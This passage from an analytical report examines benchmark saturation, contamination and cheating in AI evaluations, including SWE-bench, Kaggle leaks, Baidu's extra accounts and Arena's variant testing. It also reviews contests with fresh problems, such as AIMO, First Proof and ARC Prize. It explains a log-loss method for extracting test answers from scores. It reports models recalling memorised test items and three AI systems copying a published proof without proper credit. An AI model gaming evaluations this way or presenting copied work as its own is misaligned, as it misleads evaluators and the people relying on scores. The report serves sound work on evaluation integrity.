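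The study found no detectable difference between public and private tests, and concluded that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of those four would be among the 29 saturated benchmarks. So even if no private test had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold on a simple count. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on secrecy, but it can't show that secrecy doesn't help.

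Saturation also doesn't indicate whether a test is contaminated. A test that has stayed secret becomes saturated once several models can do the task, while a contaminated test can look unsaturated if only some developers trained on it, because that spreads the scores out.

The study also did not compare tests that organisers replace after every round with tests they keep. The nearest cases are LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new problems over time. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, with scores around 79%, and LiveCodeBench has an index of 0.77. Fresh questions of the same difficulty won't separate models of the same ability.

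A benchmark's age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Age had a modest effect, with 43% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index.

### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

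An organiser may retire a test because models have seen the items, because the items are faulty, or because they have become too easy. Each problem needs a different remedy, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has enough detail to distinguish them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests from the project. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and stopped using it in February 2026.

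The first sign of trouble was that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining tasks might have been too hard for current models. To find out, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If no fair solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

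The faulty tasks also helped to reveal contamination, because a model that supplies an unstated detail may well have seen it in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced the option that the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record score. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, since a model familiar with a project can often predict how its developers would name things.

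OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Google's model did so from a task's ID number alone. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many each model had memorized or how much that raised its score. Measuring the effect on scores would require a matched set of new tasks, as with GSM1k.

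There is no longer much doubt that the leading labs' models memorise test problems. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned memorisation in footnotes to coding scores when they launched new models in 2026. He also cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, in which models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, though this may be partly because common types of problem are easier.

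Moving to a newer test didn't solve OpenAI's problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

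The record score of 80.3% is suspicious. The engineers who reviewed the tasks marked 34% as broken. For about 9% of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, which raises scores. The other 25% have faults that mostly make correct solutions fail. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of those tasks too, whether by luck, good guesses or memory.

A new sealed test would have dealt with the memorisation but not with the faulty tasks, and secrecy might have made those harder to find, as it did with the first ARC-AGI test. Because SWE-bench Verified is public, outsiders could check it too. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, the research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and explains that it uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems. The organiser of a single-use test has to find such faults before entrants attempt the items,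 or correct the results after announcing a winner.

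## How entrants have exploited leaks and rules

Faults in a test can also give away the answers. Carelessly prepared data may contain a pattern unrelated to the problem, and an entrant who notices it can beat people who are trying to solve the problem. Some entrants have also stolen answers, opened extra accounts, or tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. A new test set each round would have prevented some of these incidents, but fewer than one might expect.

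### Accidental leaks

Kaggle has the longest record of such faults. Sculley and colleagues, who wrote their paper as Kaggle staff, describe leaks in four contests.

In the SETI Breakthrough Listen contest (2021), entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to real radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time and hadn't reset the file times, so entrants could tell the classes apart by timestamp. Number formats also revealed which recordings had been altered, because the code that created the signals used 16-bit numbers while the background recordings used 32-bit ones. This difference slightly shifted the mean and spread of the altered recordings, even though the organisers had taken care to match those statistics.

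The organisers of the TalkingData contest on advertising fraud (2018) accidentally sorted their data so that, among events with the same timestamp, the positive cases always came after the negative ones. In a 2023 contest on predicting how long AI models take to run, the organisers shuffled two of the five parts of the test with the same random seed, the number that determines the order a shuffling program produces. Teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order of one part to the other. In the LANL earthquake contest (2019), the leak was in a research paper that described the dataset and included summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it.

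Entrants discovered the leaks in at least three of these contests. Sculley and colleagues argue that with thousands of teams looking, someone quickly finds and shares a leak. That is plausible for obvious leaks, but a team that finds a subtle one has good reason to keep quiet. The paper doesn't describe how the organisers responded in each case.

All four contests had hidden test data, so secrecy alone didn't prevent leaks. New data would have closed the LANL leak, as long as nobody had described that data in print. In the other three contests, new data would have leaked in the same way if it had gone through the same faulty preparation. An organiser who replaces the test every round also has to prepare new data each time, and could make a mistake each time.

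Organisers also repeat known mistakes. In June 2026, eight years after the TalkingData contest, entrants on the platform Zindi (2026) reported that the order of the test rows gave away answers, and asked the organisers to shuffle the rows and rescore every submission. An easy check before launch is to train a simple program on only row numbers, file times and file sizes; if it beats chance, the test has a leak.

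Organisers can leak scores as well as items. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* reports that Kaggle's API had been disclosing private leaderboard results. Kaggle fixed the fault and denied that it was a data breach. An entrant who saw those results could have tuned a model to the private items. Retiring the items afterwards would limit the damage to one contest.

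### Working out answers from precise scores

Entrants can work out a test's answers from their scores even if the test was properly prepared. The majority-vote attack needs many submissions and recovers the answers only approximately, but some scoring rules let an entrant recover them exactly. One is log-loss, under which entrants submit probabilities and receive a penalty of −ln(p) for each item, where p is the probability they gave to the right answer.

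Suppose an entrant gives a probability of 50% on every yes/no item except three. The 50% items add the same amount to the total log loss whatever their answers. On the other three, the entrant gives odds of 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 in favour of "yes". A "no" then adds ln 2 more than a "yes" on the first item, 2·ln 2 more on the second and 4·ln 2 more on the third. Every combination of 1, 2 and 4 has a different sum, so a single score reveals all three answers.

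In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill used a method of this kind on the first stage of a cancer-screening contest, working out the answers for a small batch of items at a time. Without downloading the training data, Whitehill achieved a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth out of 848. These answers would be useless in a final ranking on new items.

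### Baidu's extra submissions

In 2015 a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu used multiple accounts to exceed the limit of two submissions a week on ImageNet's hidden test. ImageNet (2015) announced on 19 May that an unnamed group had got round the limit, and named Baidu on 2 June. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about 24 weeks, including more than 40 within five days in March. The limit allowed 48 over the whole period.

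The leading companies had very similar error rates. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu claimed 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The organisers pointed out that a team with extra submissions can pick the luckiest of many similar entries, and can also use the test to decide which methods to develop further. Luck alone probably doesn't explain Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 unrelated entries would look about 0.18 points better than it was, and the best of 200 similar entries would gain less. The benefit of using test scores to choose which methods to develop is harder to estimate.

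ImageNet's organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months. The team apologised for a "mistake". Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules. The team argued that the limit applied to each person, so five co-authors could make about 260 submissions between them. The blogger dswalter, in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, replies that this reading would reward whoever recruits the most collaborators. No other team seems to have read the rule this way, and Baidu's team made more submissions than all the others combined.

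A final ranking on new items would have removed most of the benefit of extra accounts, including the part that worried the organisers about Baidu's future entries. Extra accounts would still have helped, though. If each account can nominate two final entries, as on Kaggle, a team with 30 accounts gets 60 chances to score well by luck.

### Stolen answers in the PetFinder contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find a home. The winning team of three received $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and hidden them in encoded form in its program. The program used the real answer for only one pet in ten, so that the score wouldn't look too good. The decoding functions had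 ordinary names such as "get_dict" and "process".

Nobody noticed for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, volunteered to help PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use and found the encoded answers while working through the code. He calculated that without them the program would have scored 0.43 and finished about 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, but correcting a tenth of the answers should raise 0.43 only to about 0.49, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

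Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it held mainly responsible, who lost his job at a software company. He apologised, said he would return the prize money, and explained that he had wanted ranking points more than cash.

New test items from the same website would have had the same weakness, because each pet's outcome was probably online before the contest ended. Running the program offline wouldn't have helped either, since the answers were already inside it. The contest needed test items whose answers didn't exist yet, such as pets listed after the submission freeze.

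### A model trained on reworded test questions

A language model can also learn the answers to a public test by accident. This happened in 2026 with Soofi S, an open model built by a German research consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that its training data included reworded questions from GPQA, an advanced science test, in English and in machine-translated German.

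The consortium had meant to include only the practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks in the training data. GPQA has no practice questions, but its publishers released the whole test under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test. Outsiders who examined the published training data found the test questions shortly after release.

The leak had not been noticeable from the scores. During the last part of the main training, the model's score on the hardest section of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 11 points, compared with 18 on a coding test and 9 on a test of general science knowledge. The dataset containing the questions made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

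The consortium withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. A further audit found that three other benchmarks, none used in the report, had entered the training data for the same reason. The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved sources and searches its training data for word sequences that match test items. The list would have caught this mistake, but the search might have missed it because the questions were reworded and partly translated.

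In The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), one of the consortium's researchers said the discovery showed the value of open training data. That seems right, and it also suggests that outsiders would have difficulty finding similar mistakes by companies that don't publish their data. A sealed test written after training would have prevented the problem. Of all the incidents here, this one is the strongest argument for replacing the test every round.

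### Testing many variants and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Visitors submit new prompts every day, so there is no fixed test set to leak. Developers could still influence the ranking by choosing which of their results to make public.

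*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons covering 243 models and found that some developers tested many unnamed variants of a model, then released only one. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while no academic lab tested any.

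The rating of the best of many variants is partly luck, like the score of the winner of a large contest. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

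The paper's simulations are weaker evidence of the size of the effect. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, as the site was then called, objects that these numbers depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

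LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant voters like most. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena considers this kind of selection useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It may be useful to the developer, but it makes the comparison unfair to a competitor who entered only once. The software developer Simon Willison similarly criticized LMArena's first public response for not addressing that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

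The two sides also dispute whether the policy was secret. LMArena points to rules from March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, said it would list only publicly released models. In its reply, LMArena also says that it lets any developer test as many variants as its systems can handle, but it promises to "explicitly state" this permission in future, which suggests that the earlier rules had not. Singh and colleagues also have a stake in the dispute, since several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

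Private tests also let developers collect users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this is weak evidence about human votes because a language model judges ArenaHard. The size of the gain on Arena itself is therefore unknown, but some gain is likely because new visitors often ask the same kinds of questions as earlier ones.

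Arena has since changed some of its rules, partly because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was updating its policies. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither.

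A contest with a sealed test would have the same problem if developers could enter many variants or withdraw after seeing their scores. To prevent this, the organiser has to limit entries per developer and publish every result.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge dispute

In 2020 Facebook disqualified the apparent winners of a $1 million contest to detect manipulated videos. The dispute was over the rules on training data, and nobody accused the team of seeing the test set.

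Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) describes a well-protected test, in which entrants submitted code that Facebook ran on 10,000 videos they had never seen. The top five finishers had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. The best public accuracy was 82.56%, while the winner reached 65.18% on the unseen videos. Overfitting can't explain all of that drop, because Facebook had deliberately made the final test harder.

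The team that came first in the preliminary standings, All Faces Are Real, had trained its model partly on faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports that the rules allowed outside data if every entrant could get it free and the team posted it on the contest forum. The team said it had done this. Facebook relied on a separate rule about the documentation winners must provide, and asked the team for permission from the people in the videos, whom the team could not identify. The final table lists the team seventh.

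Facebook had a reasonable concern about using people's faces without their consent, but it should have settled the question before the deadline. Another entrant, Selim Seferbekov, had asked about YouTube videos and waited three months without an answer. He became the winner after the disqualification. A new test set would not have affected the dispute.

### Kaggle's countermeasures

Kaggle protects hidden items mainly by running entrants' programs offline. This prevents entrants from labeling the items by hand, but a program can still exploit row order or look up stolen answers stored in it.

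Kaggle also limits daily submissions, which slows down anyone trying to learn from the scores. At five a day, a team can still make about 450 submissions in three months. The majority-vote attack could use these to gain about seven points on a public leaderboard with 4,000 yes/no items, but the gain would disappear on the private items. The limit of two final choices also reduces the effect of luck. If all entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.75 for the highest of 200.

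Prize winners have to hand over their code for review, which may deter some cheats. One entrant in the Zindi discussion expected organisers to catch anyone who had used the leak. In the PetFinder contest, however, a determined team got past the review. The rules there required winners to use an open-source licence but did not require them to publish their programs. Minixhofer wanted publication to be compulsory so that rivals could inspect the code. Sculley and colleagues note that contests now often encourage or require publication.

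The strongest protection is to score entries against answers that don't exist until after the deadline, as CAFA 5 did. In the WSDM Cup, entrants predicted which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and the organisers scored the finished entries on later conversations.

The table below sorts the abuses by how well retiring the test after each round would work against them. "Delays" means that entrants lose their advantage when the round ends but can rebuild it in the next.

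| Abuse | Effect of retirement | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on published test items, by accident or on purpose | Stops it | Checking training data against known tests |
| Working out answers from scores and reusing them in a later round | Stops it | Less precise scores |
| Opening extra accounts to get more attempts | Delays it | Identity checks and one entry per organisation |
| Using private scores that the platform has exposed | Delays it | Withholding private scores from the public system until the end |
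| Exploiting row order, file times or number formats | Leaves it untouched | Testing whether these details alone predict the answers |
| Looking up answers that exist outside the test | Leaves it untouched | Using answers that don't exist until after the freeze |
| Training on the style of question that a test always uses | Leaves it untouched | New kinds of task |
| Testing many variants and publishing the best score | Leaves it untouched | A limit on entries and publication of every score |
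| Using training data of disputed legality | Leaves it untouched | Binding answers to entrants' questions before the deadline |

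## Prizes that write new problems for every round

An organiser who wants to prevent these abuses has to decide who supplies the new problems, who sees them early and what to publish afterwards. Four competitions have made different choices.

| | AI Mathematical Olympiad | First Proof | ARC Prize | Konwinski Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | Commissioned problem setters | Mathematicians' unpublished research | The organisers' own puzzle and game designers | Bugs reported on GitHub after the deadline |
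| Hidden items | 100 in a round | 10 in a round | 240 in ARC-AGI-2, plus the games of ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the supply of new bugs |
| Who sees them before scoring ends | Setters and organisers | Contributors, referees, editors and the AI companies tested | Organisers and human testers, plus AI companies for the semi-private set | Anyone, but only after the freeze |
| Feedback to entrants | A running score on 50 problems | None | A running score on hidden items | A provisional score on older tasks |
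| Published afterwards | Winners' methods | Problems, solutions, referee reports, logs and code | Winners' code and some retired items | The tasks are public from the start |

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, was set up to encourage the development of an openly available model that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. It has run three "progress prizes" on Kaggle since 2024. Every problem has a whole number as its answer, so software can mark answers instantly. Scores on fifty hidden problems determine the public leaderboard rankings, and scores on another fifty decide the winner. Entrants must use downloadable models, and Kaggle runs their programs offline.

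The winner of the first prize solved 29 of the 50 final problems, and the winner of the second solved 34. AIMO has not run a matched test that would make these scores comparable. The first prize used problems like those in intermediate school contests. For the second, AIMO commissioned 100 new problems at the level of national olympiads and published ten more as examples, according to *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, the announcement posted by Rute (2024). The problems for the third went up to IMO level. The official winning score for the third prize is harder to confirm. Wizwand's *AIMO* page, an unofficial collection of results, lists 46, which fits a competitor's statement that nobody reached 47.

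A higher score on harder problems suggests progress, but these scores don't measure how much. Even if the first two sets had been equally hard, the difference between two scores near 30 out of 50 has a standard error of about five problems, as large as the gap between the winners. The available models also changed, and many teams in the third contest built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released after the second contest had finished. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on the third prize, argues that the choice of model mattered more than clever ways of running it.

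The public score can also mislead entrants. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's team went into the last days of the second contest discouraged because its public score had stopped improving. The team then came first on the final problems. Its program had five hours and four modest graphics processors to solve all 50 problems, or about six minutes per problem.

### Testing o3-preview on the leftover problems

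Because AIMO had kept the second contest's problems unpublished, it could also arrange a test of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on the 50 problems from the public leaderboard. The model solved more than 40 of them with a small amount of computation and a few more with a large amount.

A larger budget lets a model make more attempts at each problem and compare them. This can help with problems the model solves only occasionally, but it could already solve most of the problems on the small budget, so the extra computing could add only a few points. The budget matters more for the comparison with Kaggle's entrants, who had six minutes a problem on cheap hardware, so some of OpenAI's lead came from its computers. NVIDIA's score of 34 was also on the other 50 problems, so subtracting it from o3-preview's score would be misleading. AIMO's headline in September 2025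 was that the gap between commercial and open models on olympiad mathematics was shrinking.

The test exposed all 50 problems to OpenAI, but this did not harm the third contest, which used new ones. An organiser who retires problems without publishing them can use them once more to test a model that could not enter the contest.

### Why erratic programs did well in the third contest

The third contest offered a much larger prize to a team that reached 47 out of 50. By 1 December 2025 the best public score was 38, according to a forum thread, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). One entrant later shared a program that had scored 44 on the public leaderboard. The final ranking differed sharply from the public one.

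*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) explains, from a competitor's perspective, that most teams had a model attempt each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. With 20 attempts per problem, an open model could produce the right answer at least once on 47 of the 50 problems, but the difficulty was recognising which answer was right.

Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A program that takes the most common of a hundred answers will be right only about 1% of the time, so on such a problem it would do better to stop after fewer attempts.

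The contest's rules added a second source of luck. The harness presented the problems in random order, a program had to answer each before receiving the next, and one time limit covered the whole set. A program that spent ten minutes on a hard problem could not predict whether five more hard ones were coming. In the luckiest run, it would answer the easy problems quickly, spend its time on those of medium difficulty, and happen to find the right answers to the hardest within a few attempts. Nakago found that aggressive time management lowered a program's average score but made the score vary more.

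That is a good trade when only the top few places win money. Suppose a cautious program averages 41 problems with a standard deviation of 1.5, and an erratic one averages 39 with a standard deviation of 3. The cautious program scores higher in most runs, but it reaches 45 only about once in 260 runs, while the erratic one does so about once in 44. If 200 teams enter the erratic program, four or five of them should reach 45, close to Nakago's estimate of four. A team with the cautious program then has almost no chance of winning. This adds to the inflation of winning scores calculated earlier, because entrants have a reason to make their programs more erratic.

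Nakago proposes showing programs all the problems at the start, so that they can plan their time. This would remove much of the luck without making the problems easier, and would use expensive processors more efficiently. Nakago also proposes accepting several answers to each problem, each with a stated confidence. A program with two plausible answers would then no longer have to choose one. Nakago concedes that such scores would be harder to understand and would help entrants probe the leaderboard. The log-loss attack described earlier shows how serious such probing could be, although answers extracted from the public problems would still be useless on the final ones.

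The first change seems clearly worth making. Some luck would still affect the attempts, but averaging several runs would reduce it. An organiser could save money by rerunning only the leading entries.

### From answers to proofs

A whole-number answer is easy to mark, but a program can reach it by a lucky guess or a faulty argument. In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts will instead grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. Entrants may build only on three families of fully open models, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose developers publish the training data as well as the model. Outsiders can therefore search that data for similar problems, which they can't do with most downloadable models. However, six problems give a very coarse ranking, even with partial credit.

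Human grading also guards against a program's inflated estimate of its own score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially entered the 2026 IMO, a contest with new secret problems every year. The paper reports that the system's automatic checkers put its work at about 32 points out of 42 at the deadline. The official graders gave it 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

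The run used about 4,800 processor-hours on six problems, while the second AIMO contest allowed 20 processor-hours for all 50. The processors were different, but the gap is so wide that AIMO scores are best read as a measure of what open models can do with limited computing time.

### First Proof

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove results from current mathematical research. Its organisers, the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, ask colleagues for problems they have solved but not yet published. Research produces these problems anyway, so nobody has to invent new ones for the contest.

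The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers published ten problems, gave the public a week to solve them, and posted encrypted answers so that nobody could accuse them of changing the solutions later. In *First Proof* (2026), they said ten questions were too few for a benchmark and that they had no formal grading scheme. Some of the submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and it was hard to tell how much help the systems had received. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledged that for some problems the company had used human judgment to choose the best of several attempts.

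For the second batch the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Contributors supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance what was new about it and how hard it was. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. They tried the problem on several models under zero-data-retention terms. The organisers dropped two candidates because the answer followed quickly from published work.
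3. A human expert checked each contributor's proof.
4. Each AI system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. It could look up papers online.
5. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and gave each proof to two or three specialists, 30 in all.

The referees sorted proofs into four categories, from "essentially flawless" to "reject". A proof passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The organisers told the referees to treat revisions as minor if a competent specialist could fix the error and nobody would need to check the fix.

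For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing answer. ProofCouncil, built by a team led from ETH Zurich, did best. It used models from several companies to check and improve answers from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, put its score at six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* said "six or seven". ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, and timeouts corrupted part of the run by Princeton's system. When each system gets only one run, an organiser has to decide whether such faults count as mathematical failures.

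Castelvecchi's headline could mislead, because no mathematicians sat the test. The organisers chose problems that people had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. The contributors of one problem had solved it within a few hours, while those of another had needed four to five months. The written difficulty estimates could help the organisers match later batches for difficulty, but with only ten problems, a single unusually hard one moves the score by ten percentage points.

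New problems can still be close to old ones. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places almost line by line, without properly crediting the part they had taken. Their solutions passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail a correct proof for poor citations. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a paper.

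### First Proof's October results

The June scores were out of date by October 2026, when the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. The human proofs of these problems could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many problems each one solved.

| System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
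| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more than in June, which implies that they solved seven and five in the earlier batch. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the two batches can't be pooled or used to measure a rate of improvement, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. A score of seven out of ten also has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so solving two more problems could be luck.

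The organisers had made two sensible changes to the grading. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof's correctness no longer hid missing citations. They judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions from OpenAI's model, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. The organisers also introduced a penalty for wrong proofs, which take specialists a long time to read. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank answer, and a problem counted as solved if its proof scored 0.5 or more.

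Siege made the most visible use of the option to leave problems blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined five problems, so it solved three of the five it attempted. The count of solved problems doesn't reflect this restraint, because a blank and a wrong proof both count as unsolved. If the press reports that count, developers still have a reason to submit doubtful proofs.

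First Proof concluded that open-weight systems were further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. Humanize, the only open-weight entry, solved no problems, and referees thought its work generally weaker than that of the leading model of December 2025. But this is only one entry, and its harness may have lowered its score, since MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra, the model inside it, did alone. The next batch, due in January 2027, will test open-weight and closed systems separately, which should help to show where the open ones fail.

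The contest admits only models available to the public. In June this rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a specialised mathematics system, and the unreleased full version of Claude Mythos. The scores therefore reflect what a well-funded mathematician could use at the time, and probably understate what the companies' internal systems could do.

First Proof publishes everything once grading is over, and other researchers have reused the material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned proofs and referee reports from the second batch into a test for programs that grade mathematics. Because those programs could search the web, the researchers blocked First Proof's website and GitHub and audited which pages the programs visited. *Continual Graph Memory* reports an offline run of its own system on the third batch after the batch was published, in which a second language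 model compared the results with the published answers. Such a run is useful for development but lacks the secrecy and expert refereeing of the original.

### ARC Prize's levels of secrecy

ARC Prize replaces its test less often and limits the harm from reuse by restricting who can see some of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its grid-puzzle test, has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the running leaderboard and for scoring commercial models. It uses the private set to decide the prize, and tests only programs running offline on it.

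In 2025 there was a clear winner on the private set, but no team won the grand prize. ARC Prize (2025) lists NVARC first with 24.0%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.5% and MindsAI with 12.6%. NVARC led by about nine puzzles, and its program cost 20 cents a puzzle.

For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions, the organisers first ran a three-week trial. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) gave entrants three public games to practise on. The organisers used the public scores and their own judgment to choose which entries to run on the hidden games, then ranked the finalists only on the hidden games. They promised to release these games afterwards. Screening entries this way saves computing time, but an entry that does poorly on the public games may never be run on the hidden ones, even if it generalises.

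The trial led to a full contest in 2026, with prizes for the best open-source entries at the end of June and September. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) names Tufa Labs as the June winner. In its program, a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, writes and runs code to explore each game. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the results worse. The third-placed entrant also had all the extra components turned off for the best run, and warned that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. These reports are some evidence that the hidden games work as intended, since tricks that fit familiar games seem not to carry over.

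Publishing the winning code mid-contest spreads good ideas, and both runners-up had started from an official template. It also lets later entrants build on programs selected by their scores on hidden games. The final ranking is safest if it is based on games not used in that selection.

The offline contest measures something different from ARC Prize's scores for commercial systems. The best commercial systems had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 by early September, while the June prizewinners were still experimenting with models small enough to run on Kaggle's machines. The games can still be used to rank small open programs long after the strongest systems' scores have become too close to tell apart.

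### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for an open model that could fix 90% of a set of real software bugs. Entrants had to submit their programs by March 2025. The organisers then collected new bug reports from GitHub and tested the frozen programs on them. No entrant could have trained on these bugs, because they were reported after the deadline.

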